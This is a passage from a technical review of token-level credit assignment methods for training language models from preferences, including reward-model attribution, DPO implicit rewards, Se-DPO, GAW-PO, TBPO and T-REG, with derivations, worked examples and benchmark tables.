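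It is harder to decide what to put in place of a missing segment. Cao, Zhang and colleagues say it would be ideal to have the policy rewrite the missing parts and to average the resulting scores, but they fill the gaps with blank spaces. In the example, "The capital is" received −0.4 mainly because the reward model penalized "Sydney." less when it stood alone. Reward models learn from complete responses, so their scores for text with gaps may be a poor measure of what the missing words contribute.

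Cao, Zhang and colleagues report that SCAR learned faster and reached higher reward scores than ordinary PPO and ABC on sentiment control, summarisation and instruction following. But like ABC, SCAR divides the score using the finished response, so keeping the total the same doesn't guarantee that PPO's updates lead to the best policy.

### Gradients in place of repeated scoring

Process-to-Token attribution (P2T) measures a token's influence by replacing it with a padding token, which models normally use to fill unused space. Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, presented the method at the CVPR conference in 2026. Done directly, it needs one additional scoring pass per token, or 500 for a 500-token response. P2T estimates all of the influences at once with

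$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R \cdot (e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

where $e_i$ is the token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it in the reward model) and $e_\varnothing$ is the embedding of the padding token. The gradient $\nabla_{e_i} R$ measures how quickly the score changes as each of those numbers changes. If embeddings had only two numbers, a gradient of (1, −2) and a difference of (−1, 0.5) between *Sydney* and padding would give an influence of −1 − 1 = −2.

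One forward pass computes the score, and one backward pass computes the gradients for every token. The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly between the two embeddings. This is accurate for small changes, but may not be for a change as large as replacing a word with padding.

P2T takes its scores from a process reward model and divides the reward for each step among the step's tokens. If $R$ is the step's reward, the CVPR version gives token $i$

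$$r_i = R + \omega R\, \frac{\exp(I_i)}{\sum_j \exp(I_j)}$$

Every token receives $R$ before its share is added, so the token rewards don't add up to $R$, although Wu, Tan and colleagues state there that they do. If the Sydney answer is treated as one step with a reward of −2, and the influences are 0, 0, 0, −2 and 0, the five rewards add up to −11.2 at their setting of $\omega = 0.6$. The formula also puts the larger penalties on the wrong tokens. *Sydney* has the lowest influence, so it gets the smallest share of the negative reward and ends up with −2.04, while the other four tokens get −2.29 each.

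Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) corrected this in an October revision, which makes each token's share proportional to the size of its influence, regardless of sign. At the revised setting of 0.5, *Sydney* gets −3 and the others get −2. The revision drops the claim that the total stays the same, and the total still grows with the number of tokens. P2T adds these rewards to GRPO's usual signal, so it changes the training goal instead of only dividing a fixed reward.

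With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, P2T raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 28.8% to 40.3%, and average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 48.0% to 53.8%. When every token simply received the full reward for its step, the average was 50.6%. So of the 5.8-point gain in average accuracy, 2.6 points came from adding a process reward model and 3.2 from dividing its rewards among tokens.

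The result depended on the replacement token. Accuracy was 53.8% with the padding token but 50.3% with the end-of-turn token, slightly worse than not dividing the reward. The revision suggests that inserting the end-of-turn token adds information instead of removing it, because that token is closely tied to whether a response is complete, which the reward model was trained to judge.

It is also unclear which formula produced these results, because the two versions have different formulas and settings but report the same accuracies for the main models. The CVPR version reports 52.6% and 53.8% for two ways of approximating influence, and the revision reports the same figures for signed and unsigned shares.

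### Following the policy's own update

RED compares including a token with stopping just before it, SCAR compares a segment with blank space, and P2T compares a token with padding. Zhang argues that different comparisons define different quantities, and that a model's scores are only proxies for credit unless researchers check them against interventions or continuations. For training, the most relevant comparison is with the other tokens the policy might have chosen, because making *Sydney* less probable makes alternatives such as *Canberra* more probable, rather than padding.

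Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment (DATC) makes this comparison. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, start from GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same signal $A$, and change how strongly it applies to each token. Apart from a scale factor, a token's credit is

$$d_t = p(a_t)\,C(a_t) - \sum_b p(b)^2\, C(b)$$

Here $a_t$ is the token the policy chose, $p(b)$ is the policy's probability for candidate $b$, and $C(b)$ is the score that the reward model's gradient predicts for $b$, minus the average over all candidates. A positive $d_t$ means that making the chosen token more probable should raise the score. If $A d_t$ is positive, GRPO's planned update at that token should raise the score, whether the update makes the token more or less probable. DATC then gives each token the weight

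$$w_t = T\, \mathrm{softmax}_t(A d_t / \tau)$$

and trains it with the signal $A w_t$, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\tau$ controls how concentrated the weights are. The weights average 1, so the average signal in each response is the same as in GRPO. In the main experiments no weight may exceed 4 or fall below 0.25.

Suppose the policy gives *Canberra* a probability of 2/3 and *Sydney* 1/3, and gives every other token in the answer a probability of 1. Suppose also that the gradient predicts a score of 1 for *Canberra* and −2 for *Sydney*. The probability-weighted average score is 0, so $C$ is 1 for *Canberra* and −2 for *Sydney*. The credit for *Sydney* is then $-\tfrac{2}{3} - (\tfrac{4}{9} - \tfrac{2}{9}) \approx -0.89$, and every other token's credit is 0. GRPO's signal for the answer is about −1.4. DATC rescales the credits within the response, which gives *Sydney* the maximum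 weight of 4 and every other token a weight of 0.25. Multiplying by these weights changes the signal to about −5.7 for *Sydney* and −0.35 for every other token.

Hu and colleagues tested DATC on four policies, using prompts about general questions. For Qwen3-14B-Base, they also compared DATC with P2T and RED under the same training settings. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores are the percentage of wins against reference answers. In a separate test, seven people chose the best of the four methods' answers to each of 120 prompts.

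| Method | Reward-model score | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Prompts won in human vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 10.87 | 37.4% | 28.5% | 16.7% |
| P2T | 10.96 | 36.4% | 29.7% | 15.0% |
| RED | 6.14 | 13.2% | 22.3% | 3.3% |
| DATC | 13.35 | 49.6% | 39.3% | 65.0% |
| DATC with shuffled weights | 10.73 | 32.6% | 27.0% | not tested |

The most informative control is the shuffled version, which assigned DATC's weights to random tokens within each response. It did slightly worse than plain GRPO, so DATC's gain depends on which tokens get the large weights. In another control, Hu and colleagues kept the sizes of the two gradients behind $d_t$ but ignored whether they pointed the same way. The resulting policy scored 1.5% on AlpacaEval, down from 7.0% before reinforcement learning.

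DATC's advantage was much smaller for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B, which already followed instructions well. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 72.8% to 73.7%, a gain smaller than the typical variation between DATC's training runs. The comparison also comes from the paper that introduced DATC, and it tested P2T without the mathematics tasks and process reward models P2T was designed for.

RED's poor result conflicts with the improvements Li and colleagues found. One possible reason is that GRPO has no value model to compensate for noisy prefix scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues also saw small gains with RLOO, which has no value model either. The two teams also used different reward models, and RED depends heavily on how informative the model's prefix scores are.

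Hu and colleagues prove that DATC's weights give at least as large a predicted improvement as GRPO's, but only in a simplified model where each token's probabilities change independently. In a real network, an update for one token also affects the others. Over 100 batches, the simplified prediction correlated at about 0.6 with an estimate that included these effects. That estimate used the same reward-model gradients, so the test doesn't show whether the actual scores rose as predicted.

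### What the reward model has to provide

None of these methods needs token labels or another trained credit model, but they differ in what access to the reward model they require.

| Method | Needed from the reward model | Additional computation per response | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | Attention weights | Almost none | Unchanged |
| RED | A score at every token | Almost none | Shifted by the prompt's score |
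| SCAR | Scores for incomplete responses | Up to $2^N$ evaluations for $N$ segments, fewer with grouping | Unchanged |
| P2T | Gradients | One backward pass | Grows with the number of tokens |
| DATC | Gradients and token embeddings | One backward pass and sums over the vocabulary | Average GRPO signal unchanged |

SCAR and RED could also work with a reward model offered as an online service that returns only a score, though both would need many queries. RED would have to submit every prefix separately, because it can use a single pass only when the scores at earlier tokens are available. P2T and DATC need the model's weights to compute gradients. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, DATC took 5.7% to 9.1% more GPU time than GRPO.

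ABC and DATC also require the policy and the reward model to divide text into the same tokens, which rules out many publicly available pairings. All five methods require a reward model. PPO already uses one, but a developer using DPO would have to train or obtain one.

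## Token rewards from the log-probabilities of a preference-trained model

DPO needs no reward model, but the policy it trains can still score individual tokens. A token's score depends on how much more or less probable preference training has made it. Computing the score requires the policy and the reference model, which anyone who has run DPO already has. Newer methods use these scores to train another policy, rank solutions or change DPO itself, though some bring back the additional model that DPO removed.

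### From a penalised reward to a loss on pairs

RLHF looks for a policy that earns a high reward without drifting too far from the reference model. For a prompt $x$, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

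The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. The best policy has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, substitute it into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

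Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

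DPO therefore trains the policy as if it were a reward model whose score is the scaled log-ratio. This score is the implicit reward. Since the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, the implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \beta\sum_t \Big[\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $a_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $s_t$ is all the text before it, including the prompt.

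Suppose the reference model gives *Canberra* a probability of 0.70 and *Sydney* 0.30, and that partway through training the policy gives them 0.98 and 0.02. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reward for *Sydney* is $0.1 \log(0.02/0.30) \approx -0.27$ and the reward for *Canberra* is $0.1 \log(0.98/0.70) \approx 0.03$. If both models give every other token a probability of 1, the reward for each of those tokens is 0.

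| | The | capital | is | City | . | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Sydney answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.27 | 0 | −0.27 |

The totals differ by 0.30, so the policy's implied probability that people prefer Canberra is only 0.58. The loss is 0.55, and further training would widen the gap between the totals.

### The log-ratio as a change in value

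Splitting a logarithm into a sum does not by itself make the terms useful as credit. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, gave the terms a meaning by deriving DPO again for token-by-token decisions. They show that for the best policy

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected total that any policy can achieve from $s$ onwards, counting future reward and the penalty for drifting. The right-hand side has the same form as the $\delta_t$ that PPO computes with its value model, but DPO trains no value model. The language model's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities, act as the action values $Q^*$ for this objective, and in this sense DPO fits a token-level action-value function.

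In the running example, suppose the underlying reward, given on the full stop, is 1 after *Canberra* and −2 after *Sydney*. Before the city, $V^*$ is 0.96, because always choosing *Canberra* earns 1 and incurs a drift penalty of 0.04. After *Sydney*, $V^*$ is −2. The token reward for *Sydney* is therefore 0 − 2 − 0.96 = −2.96, and the reward for the full stop after it is −2 + 0 + 2 = 0. The token rewards from a fully trained policy thus place the penalty on the wrong city instead of the full stop.

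That policy would give *Sydney* a probability of about $4\times10^{-14}$. Actual training stops far short of this, so the result describes the optimum of DPO's objective rather than a particular trained model. The result also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the summed token rewards, that both responses start from the same prompt and run to the end, and that choosing a token has only one possible outcome, which is true of text.

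Rafailov and colleagues prove that the reward can be restricted to log-ratios without loss of generality, because for any token-level reward, some log-ratio reward gives the same preferences and the same best policy. They add that how closely the learned credit matches the true credit depends on the training data.

### Whether the credit lands on the right tokens

The direct evidence in *From r to Q\** is a handful of examples. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. In a correct summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary from 38k to 250k and "entry level" to "management". When they coloured each token by its implicit reward, the false details stood out and the colours of the other tokens changed little. They describe two similar cases, one with an invented knee injury and one with an invented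 iPhone.

These examples show that DPO can locate errors without token labels, but not how often it does. The researchers planted the errors, which may be easier to detect than a model's own mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues call for larger studies.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested the rewards indirectly, using beam search, which keeps several partial responses and extends the most probable ones. In theory, searching for probable text under a DPO policy is the same as searching for high reward with the best value function. With five beams, the policy's win rate against human-preferred summaries, as judged by GPT-4, rose by 10 to 15%. With more beams, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, which they interpret as over-optimising an imperfect reward.

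Implicit rewards can also give too much importance to punctuation and line breaks, according to a finding from the paper that introduced Q-RM, cited by Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) in *Se-DPO*. They argue that this may be a feature of early training. When they tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model through DPO, only 56% of the tokens with the largest rewards early on were still among those with the largest rewards at the end. This shows that the rewards change during training, but not that the later ones are correct.

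### Perfect preferences, many token rewards

Fitting the preferences perfectly does not determine the token rewards, because shaping can move reward between tokens without changing any response's total. For example, adding 1 to the reward for *is* and subtracting 1 from the reward for whichever city follows would fit the preferences equally well.

DPO returns only one of the possible splits because the policy's probabilities have to add up to 1 at every position:

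$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta} = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = 1$$

Adding a reward of 1 on *is* would violate this because the reference model already gives *is* a probability of 1. The split comes from how language models represent probabilities rather than from people's preferences. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat it as a convention that is reproducible for a given policy and reference model.

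Changing $\beta$ can therefore shift credit between tokens. Suppose the reference model gives Sydney a probability of 0.9 after the opening "It's probably". With $\beta = 0.1$, the value after that opening is 0.77, because a policy can still switch to Canberra with little penalty, and the reward for *Sydney* is −2.77. As $\beta$ grows, the value approaches the average reward under the reference model, −1.7, and the reward for *Sydney* approaches −0.3. Most of the negative credit then falls on the opening, although the underlying rewards for the two finished answers are still 1 and −2.

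Limited data makes it easier for a policy to assign reward to the wrong token. A policy could match the 0.30 gap between the Canberra and Sydney answers without changing the probability of either city, by lowering the probability of the full stop after *Sydney* from 1 to about 0.05. It would then tend to write "The capital is Sydney, Australia". The loss on this pair would be the same, but the full stop would get the negative reward instead of *Sydney*.

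### Negative rewards on good tokens

A negative implicit reward does not mean a token is bad. In the example, the average reward for the city, weighted by the reference model's probabilities, is 0.70 × 0.034 − 0.30 × 0.271 ≈ −0.058. Rafailov and colleagues show that this average equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ at every position, so it is negative wherever the policy has changed.

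This helps explain why DPO often makes even the preferred responses less probable. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on those responses first, which makes them typical of its output, and the average reward for typical output has to fall. DPO only requires the rewards for the rejected responses to fall further.

Token-level DPO (TDPO) corrects for this average. As Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, describe its derivation, the advantage of token $a$ is

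$$A(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

The second term raises *Canberra* from 0.03 to 0.09 and *Sydney* from −0.27 to −0.21, so the weighted average is 0. When two responses are compared, this term cancels over their shared prefix. After they diverge, it makes the loss depend on how far the policy has drifted along each response.

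TDPO still applies one preference to the whole response and trains no additional model. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. It averaged 67.9% with Llama 3 8B, above DPO's 66.2%, but 58.4% with Mistral 7B, below DPO's 59.3%.

### Training a second policy on the rewards

Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO) first trains a model with DPO and then runs PPO with that model's token rewards. Selective Preference Optimization (SePO) uses a separately trained model's token rewards to select which tokens to train on. Both methods avoid token labels but train an additional language model.

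For RTO, there is a theoretical reason to ask what the second stage adds. Suppose PPO receives only the DPO model's rewards and has the same drift penalty. Its objective is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{DPO}})$$

The best possible result is the DPO model. Improving on it requires something more, such as an additional reward or a weaker penalty. Halving the penalty, for example, would exaggerate the changes DPO made and lower the probability of *Sydney* from 0.02 to about 0.001. This could help if DPO had stopped too early, but it would also exaggerate any mistakes.

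### The same ratio trained on right and wrong answers

For mathematics, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, turned the log-ratio into a process reward model. Their implicit process reward model learns only from whether each solution reaches the right answer. With $r_\theta(y)$ as the log-ratio reward for a whole solution and $l$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, one version of the loss is

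$$\mathcal{L} = -\,l\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(y)\big) - (1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_\theta(y))\big)$$

Unlike DPO, this loss doesn't need pairs, so it works for problems with only one solution. Other versions use the DPO loss or related ones. After training, the reward for a step is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens.

Yuan and colleagues justify this with an identity. If $q_t$ is the sum of the log-ratio rewards up to token $t$, then

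$$q_t = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{\le t})}\big[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}\big]$$

The running total is a kind of average of the final scores of the completions the reference model could write from that point. It lies between the ordinary average, which it approaches for large $\beta$, and the best possible score, which it approaches for small $\beta$. The identity holds for any two language models, including untrained ones. It guarantees that the partial scores agree with the model's own final scores, but both could be wrong.

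The evidence for correctness is therefore empirical. Yuan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each. They used it to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The solutions came from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the original 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They scored each solution by its lowest step reward. The table gives the average share of problems for which the chosen solution was right.

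| Scorer | Labels used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio with DPO loss | Right or wrong answers | 50.4% |
| Log-ratio with the loss above | Right or wrong answers | 48.4% |
| Log-ratio with KTO loss | Right or wrong answers | 45.7% |
| Math-Shepherd, retrained | Steps, labelled by sampling continuations | 47.8% |
| AutoPSV, retrained | Steps, labelled by a trained verifier | 45.7% |
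| Original Llama model's own probabilities | None for this task | 45.8% |

The choice of loss makes a large difference. With the DPO loss, the log-ratio beat Math-Shepherd by 2.6 points, but with KTO, a loss for unpaired examples, it did no better than ranking solutions by the original model's probabilities. The best two publicly available process reward models reached 49.1%, though they had different training data. Yuan and colleagues do not describe any of the competing models as trained on human step labels, so the comparison does not show whether the log-ratio can replace a dataset like PRM800K.

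The clearest advantage is that development takes less computation. Math-Shepherd samples eight continuations from each step to estimate whether the step can still lead to a right answer, so a ten-step solution needs 80 additional samples. Collecting data for Math-Shepherd and training it took 38.8 times as much computation as doing the same for the version with the loss above. Training the DPO version further on Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve it, though Yuan and colleagues caution that the labels were noisy and that they may not have used them in the best way.

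The scorer cannot also serve as the policy, because training with the DPO loss reduced the share of test problems the Llama model solved from 45.2% to 25.8%. A developer has to train a separate model and normally also load the reference model to compute the ratio. Compared with an ordinary process reward model, using both models increased the total time for generating and scoring solutions by half when a 7-billion-parameter model wrote them, and by a tenth when a 70-billion-parameter model did. Leaving out the reference model during scoring made little difference to accuracy here, probably because the original Llama model had already had preference training.

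### Recomputing token weights during DPO

DPO adds up the token rewards with equal weight. Se-DPO, short for self-evolving DPO, multiplies each one by a credit $c_t$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t c_t^w\, \hat r_t^w - \sum_t c_t^l\, \hat r_t^l\Big)$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the implicit reward for token $t$. Zhao and colleagues treat it as a noisy measurement of a true reward $r_t$ with noise variance $\sigma_t^2$. If the noise is independent across tokens, the weights that minimise the total noise for a given amount of signal are

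$$c_t \propto \frac{|r_t|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

If two tokens have the same true reward but one has four times the noise variance, the noisier one should get a quarter of the other's weight. The true reward and noise variance can't be observed, so Se-DPO uses the size of the implicit reward for $|r_t|$ and the reference model's entropy for $\sigma_t^2$. Entropy is high where the reference model spreads its probability over many tokens. Zhao and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.86 between entropy and how much a token's reward fluctuated late in training.

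A network with 65 parameters combines the two inputs into a credit. Se-DPO scales the credits in each response so that they average 1, and recomputes them at every training step after a short warm-up. The table compares Se-DPO with DPO on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard win rates and MT-Bench grades.

| Base model and annotator | AlpacaEval: DPO / Se-DPO | Arena-Hard: DPO / Se-DPO | MT-Bench: DPO / Se-DPO |
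|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, PairRM | 41.7% / 47.2% | 30.4% / 42.6% | 8.0 / 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, ArmoRM | 40.8% / 50.6% | 36.2% / 43.3% | 8.2 / 6.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ArmoRM | 29.6% / 34.2% | 23.2% / 28.8% | 7.9 / 8.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ArmoRM | 40.8% / 44.4% | 26.4% / 29.6% | 8.0 / 7.9 |

The win rates improved for every model, but the larger model's MT-Bench grades fell. With PairRM labels, Se-DPO scored above 9 on writing and below 5 on reasoning, coding and mathematics. With ArmoRM labels, its AlpacaEval answers were about 20% longer than DPO's, though it still led by 9 points after a correction for length.

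Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the gain to updating the credits. On the 8-billion-parameter model with ArmoRM labels, freezing the credits after the warm-up gave 41.2% on AlpacaEval, barely above DPO. But the warm-up is only about the first 4% of training, when the implicit rewards are still small and noisy. Freezing credits from a fully trained model would be a better test of whether they need to keep changing.

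The preference loss also trains the credit network, which has no separate target for correct credit. The network can reduce the loss by giving more weight to any token that already separates the preferred response from the rejected one. If DPO had wrongly given a line break a low reward, Se-DPO could reinforce that mistake.

### Protecting good tokens in rejected responses

A rejected response usually contains text worth keeping, but DPO penalises all of it. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) reduces the penalty on tokens whose gradients point the same way as the preferred response's gradient. A token's gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that token more probable, so penalising one of these tokens tends to make the preferred response less probable as well.

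For each rejected token, GAW-PO takes the dot product of its gradient with two others, one for the preferred response in the same pair and one averaged over all preferred responses. The larger result is $s_t$, and the token's weight is

$$w_t = \sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

The fraction lies between −1 and 1, so every token in a rejected response gets a weight between 0.27 and 0.73. The most harmful token gets at most 2.7 times the weight of the most useful one, and even that token gets a weaker penalty than under DPO. Tokens in preferred responses keep a weight of 1.

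This also affects text that both answers share. In ordinary DPO, the rewards for "The capital is" cancel between the Canberra and Sydney answers. If GAW-PO gave those three tokens a weight of 0.27 in the Sydney answer, 73% of their reward in the Canberra answer would remain, and training would directly make the shared opening more probable. That may help prevent the fall in preferred responses' probabilities, but it doesn't identify the token that caused the preference.

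Dutulescu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks. GAW-PO averaged 41.99% and DPO 41.02%. Two benchmarks, one on reasoning and one on coding, account for nearly three quarters of the net gain. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GAW-PO scored 29.8%, below DPO's 33.3% and the starting model's 31.5%.

The difference was much larger with a weaker drift penalty. As $\beta$ fell below 0.01, DPO's performance collapsed, while GAW-PO's average rose to 47.8% at $\beta = 0.002$, higher than DPO's average at any setting. Dutulescu and colleagues report that random or uniform weights with the same average did worse, so a smaller overall penalty does not explain the whole gain. However, they used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, twenty times the rate Nguyen and colleagues used for DPO, which may have made DPO less stable.

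GAW-PO computes its weights once, before training. This conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' argument that fixed credits become outdated. However, the two methods measure different things, and neither team tested the other's method.

### A preference at every position

Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), the method in *TokenRatio*, replaces the single preference between responses with a preference at each position. It compares the fourth token of the preferred response with the fourth token of the rejected one, and so on. At position $t$, the model's ratio is

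$$R_t = \left[\frac{\pi(y_t^l\mid s_t^l)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t^l\mid s_t^l)}{\pi(y_t^w\mid s_t^w)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t^w\mid s_t^w)}\; w_t\right]^{\beta}$$

Training pushes this ratio towards the odds that people would prefer the rejected response's token. The Bregman divergence in the name is a general measure of the mismatch. At the settings Nguyen and colleagues chose, the loss at each position reduces to $(R_t + \log R_t - 1)/4$, which falls as $R_t$ falls. With the probabilities in the earlier table, $R_t$ for the two cities is 0.74, down from 1 at the start of training.

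The two tokens usually follow different text, and the weight $w_t$ corrects for this. Without it, TBPO would lower the probability of the full stop after *Sydney* just because it belongs to the rejected answer. With an exact weight, TBPO would attribute the difference between the two answers to the text before the full stop and leave that probability unchanged. TBPO-Q trains a small output layer to estimate the weight, while TBPO-A estimates it from how far the policy has drifted from the reference model.

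Nguyen and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large model trained this way reaches the best policy, provided people's preferences follow the paper's token-level formula. That formula calculates the probability of preferring one partial response to another by multiplying the preference probabilities at each position. For two identical three-token openings, it gives 0.125 in each direction instead of the expected 0.5. The loss also ignores positions beyond the length of the shorter response, so a rambling end to a longer rejected answer has no direct effect.

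Despite these weaknesses in the theory, TBPO scored higher than DPO in tests by Nguyen and colleagues. On the same six benchmarks as TDPO, its two versions averaged 70.4% and 70.5% with Llama 3 8B, about 4 points above DPO. With Mistral 7B they averaged 61.0% and 60.7%, about 1.5 points above DPO. Fixing $w_t$ at 1 gave 68.4% with Llama, so about half of the gain came from the correction. When the researchers swapped the labels on 10% of the pairs, both versions still scored above 67%, higher than DPO with correct labels.

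### What the methods add to DPO

Most of these methods use the policy and reference model that DPO already loads, but they differ in what else they train and compute.

| Method | Additional model to train | Additional computation |
|---|---|---|
| RTO | A DPO model | PPO after DPO |
| SePO | A model to score tokens | Training and running that model |
| TDPO | None | 33% more training time |
| Implicit process reward model | The scorer itself | Usually two models to score each solution |
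| Se-DPO | A 65-parameter network | 7% more training time |
| TBPO-Q | A small output layer | 54% more training time |
| TBPO-A | None | 41% more training time |
| GAW-PO | None | 63 GPU-hours before training |

GAW-PO adds proportionally less compute the more often a developer reuses the weights. One training run took about 40 GPU-hours, so computing the weights more than doubles the GPU-hours for a single run but adds only about 16% to the total for ten runs on the same data.

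The training times also exclude the computation used to label the preferences. Zhao and colleagues count Se-DPO as needing no external model, and it doesn't need one to assign credit to tokens. But in these experiments they created its preference pairs by generating five responses to each prompt and ranking them with PairRM or ArmoRM, which are both trained models.

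## Token rewards from prompting one model in two ways

DPO's implicit rewards compare a model before and after preference training. A single frozen model can also provide two probabilities for each token in a response, one under each of two different prompts. In contrastive prompting, one prompt is an instruction to write good text and the other is an instruction to write bad text. A token that is more probable under the first prompt gets a positive score. Computing these scores requires no token labels or additional training, but the results depend heavily on the content of the prompts and how the scores are used in training.

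### Scoring a response under opposite instructions

*T-REG* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), short for token-level reward regularization, combined contrastive prompting with DPO. It uses two prompts, which both contain the user's question and the response and ask for a rewrite that stays close to the original. One asks for a better response and the other for a worse one, judged on helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity.

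T-REG puts the original response where the rewrite would go and computes each token's probability under both prompts, without generating either rewrite. If the response is "The capital is Sydney.", a model that can answer correctly should give the first three words a high probability under both prompts, but give *Sydney* a lower probability when prompted for a better rewrite than when prompted for a worse one.

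If $p_+$ is a token's probability under the prompt for a better rewrite and $p_-$ its probability under the other, the token's score is

$$\hat r_t = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_+}{p_-}\right) - 0.5 = \frac{p_+}{p_+ + p_-} - 0.5$$

A token with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20 under the two prompts scores 0.60/0.80 − 0.5 = 0.25, and one with 0.05 and 0.20 scores 0.05/0.25 − 0.5 = −0.30. The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so 0.006 and 0.002 also give 0.25. It always lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which stops a few extreme ratios from dominating training.

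T-REG scores tokens with the reference model, which DPO already loads. Scoring takes two forward passes per response, or four per preference pair, and no text generation. Since the reference model doesn't change, a developer could compute all the scores once, before training.

### Adjusting DPO instead of replacing it

One could use these scores directly as rewards in PPO. Zhou and colleagues advise against this because automatically generated token rewards are often wrong, and their total may not agree with the preference label. If the Sydney answer's scores totalled 0.1 and the Canberra answer's totalled 0, training on the scores alone would favour the Sydney answer.

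T-REG therefore keeps the DPO loss and adds a regulariser, an extra term that nudges training without replacing its main goal:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, w\, \beta \sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}} \sum_t \hat r_t \log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new term, and $w$ is the weight that DPO's own gradient gives the pair. This weight is close to 1 when the policy ranks the two responses wrongly and close to 0 once it ranks them correctly by a wide margin.

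Adding the two gradients shows the effect on each token. Training raises the log-probability of a token in the preferred response with strength $\beta w(1 + \alpha\hat r_t)$ and lowers that of a token in the rejected response with strength $\beta w(1 - \alpha\hat r_t)$. The table gives these strengths as multiples of DPO's for $\alpha = 0.5$, the largest value Zhou and colleagues tried.

| Token score | Upward push if preferred | Downward push if rejected |
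|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.125 | 0.875 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.30 | 0.85 | 1.15 |

The scores can change the strength of DPO's update by at most 25% and can't reverse its direction, so a wrong score does limited damage. But DPO still makes an error in a preferred response more probable, with at least three quarters of the usual strength.

### Results on general instructions

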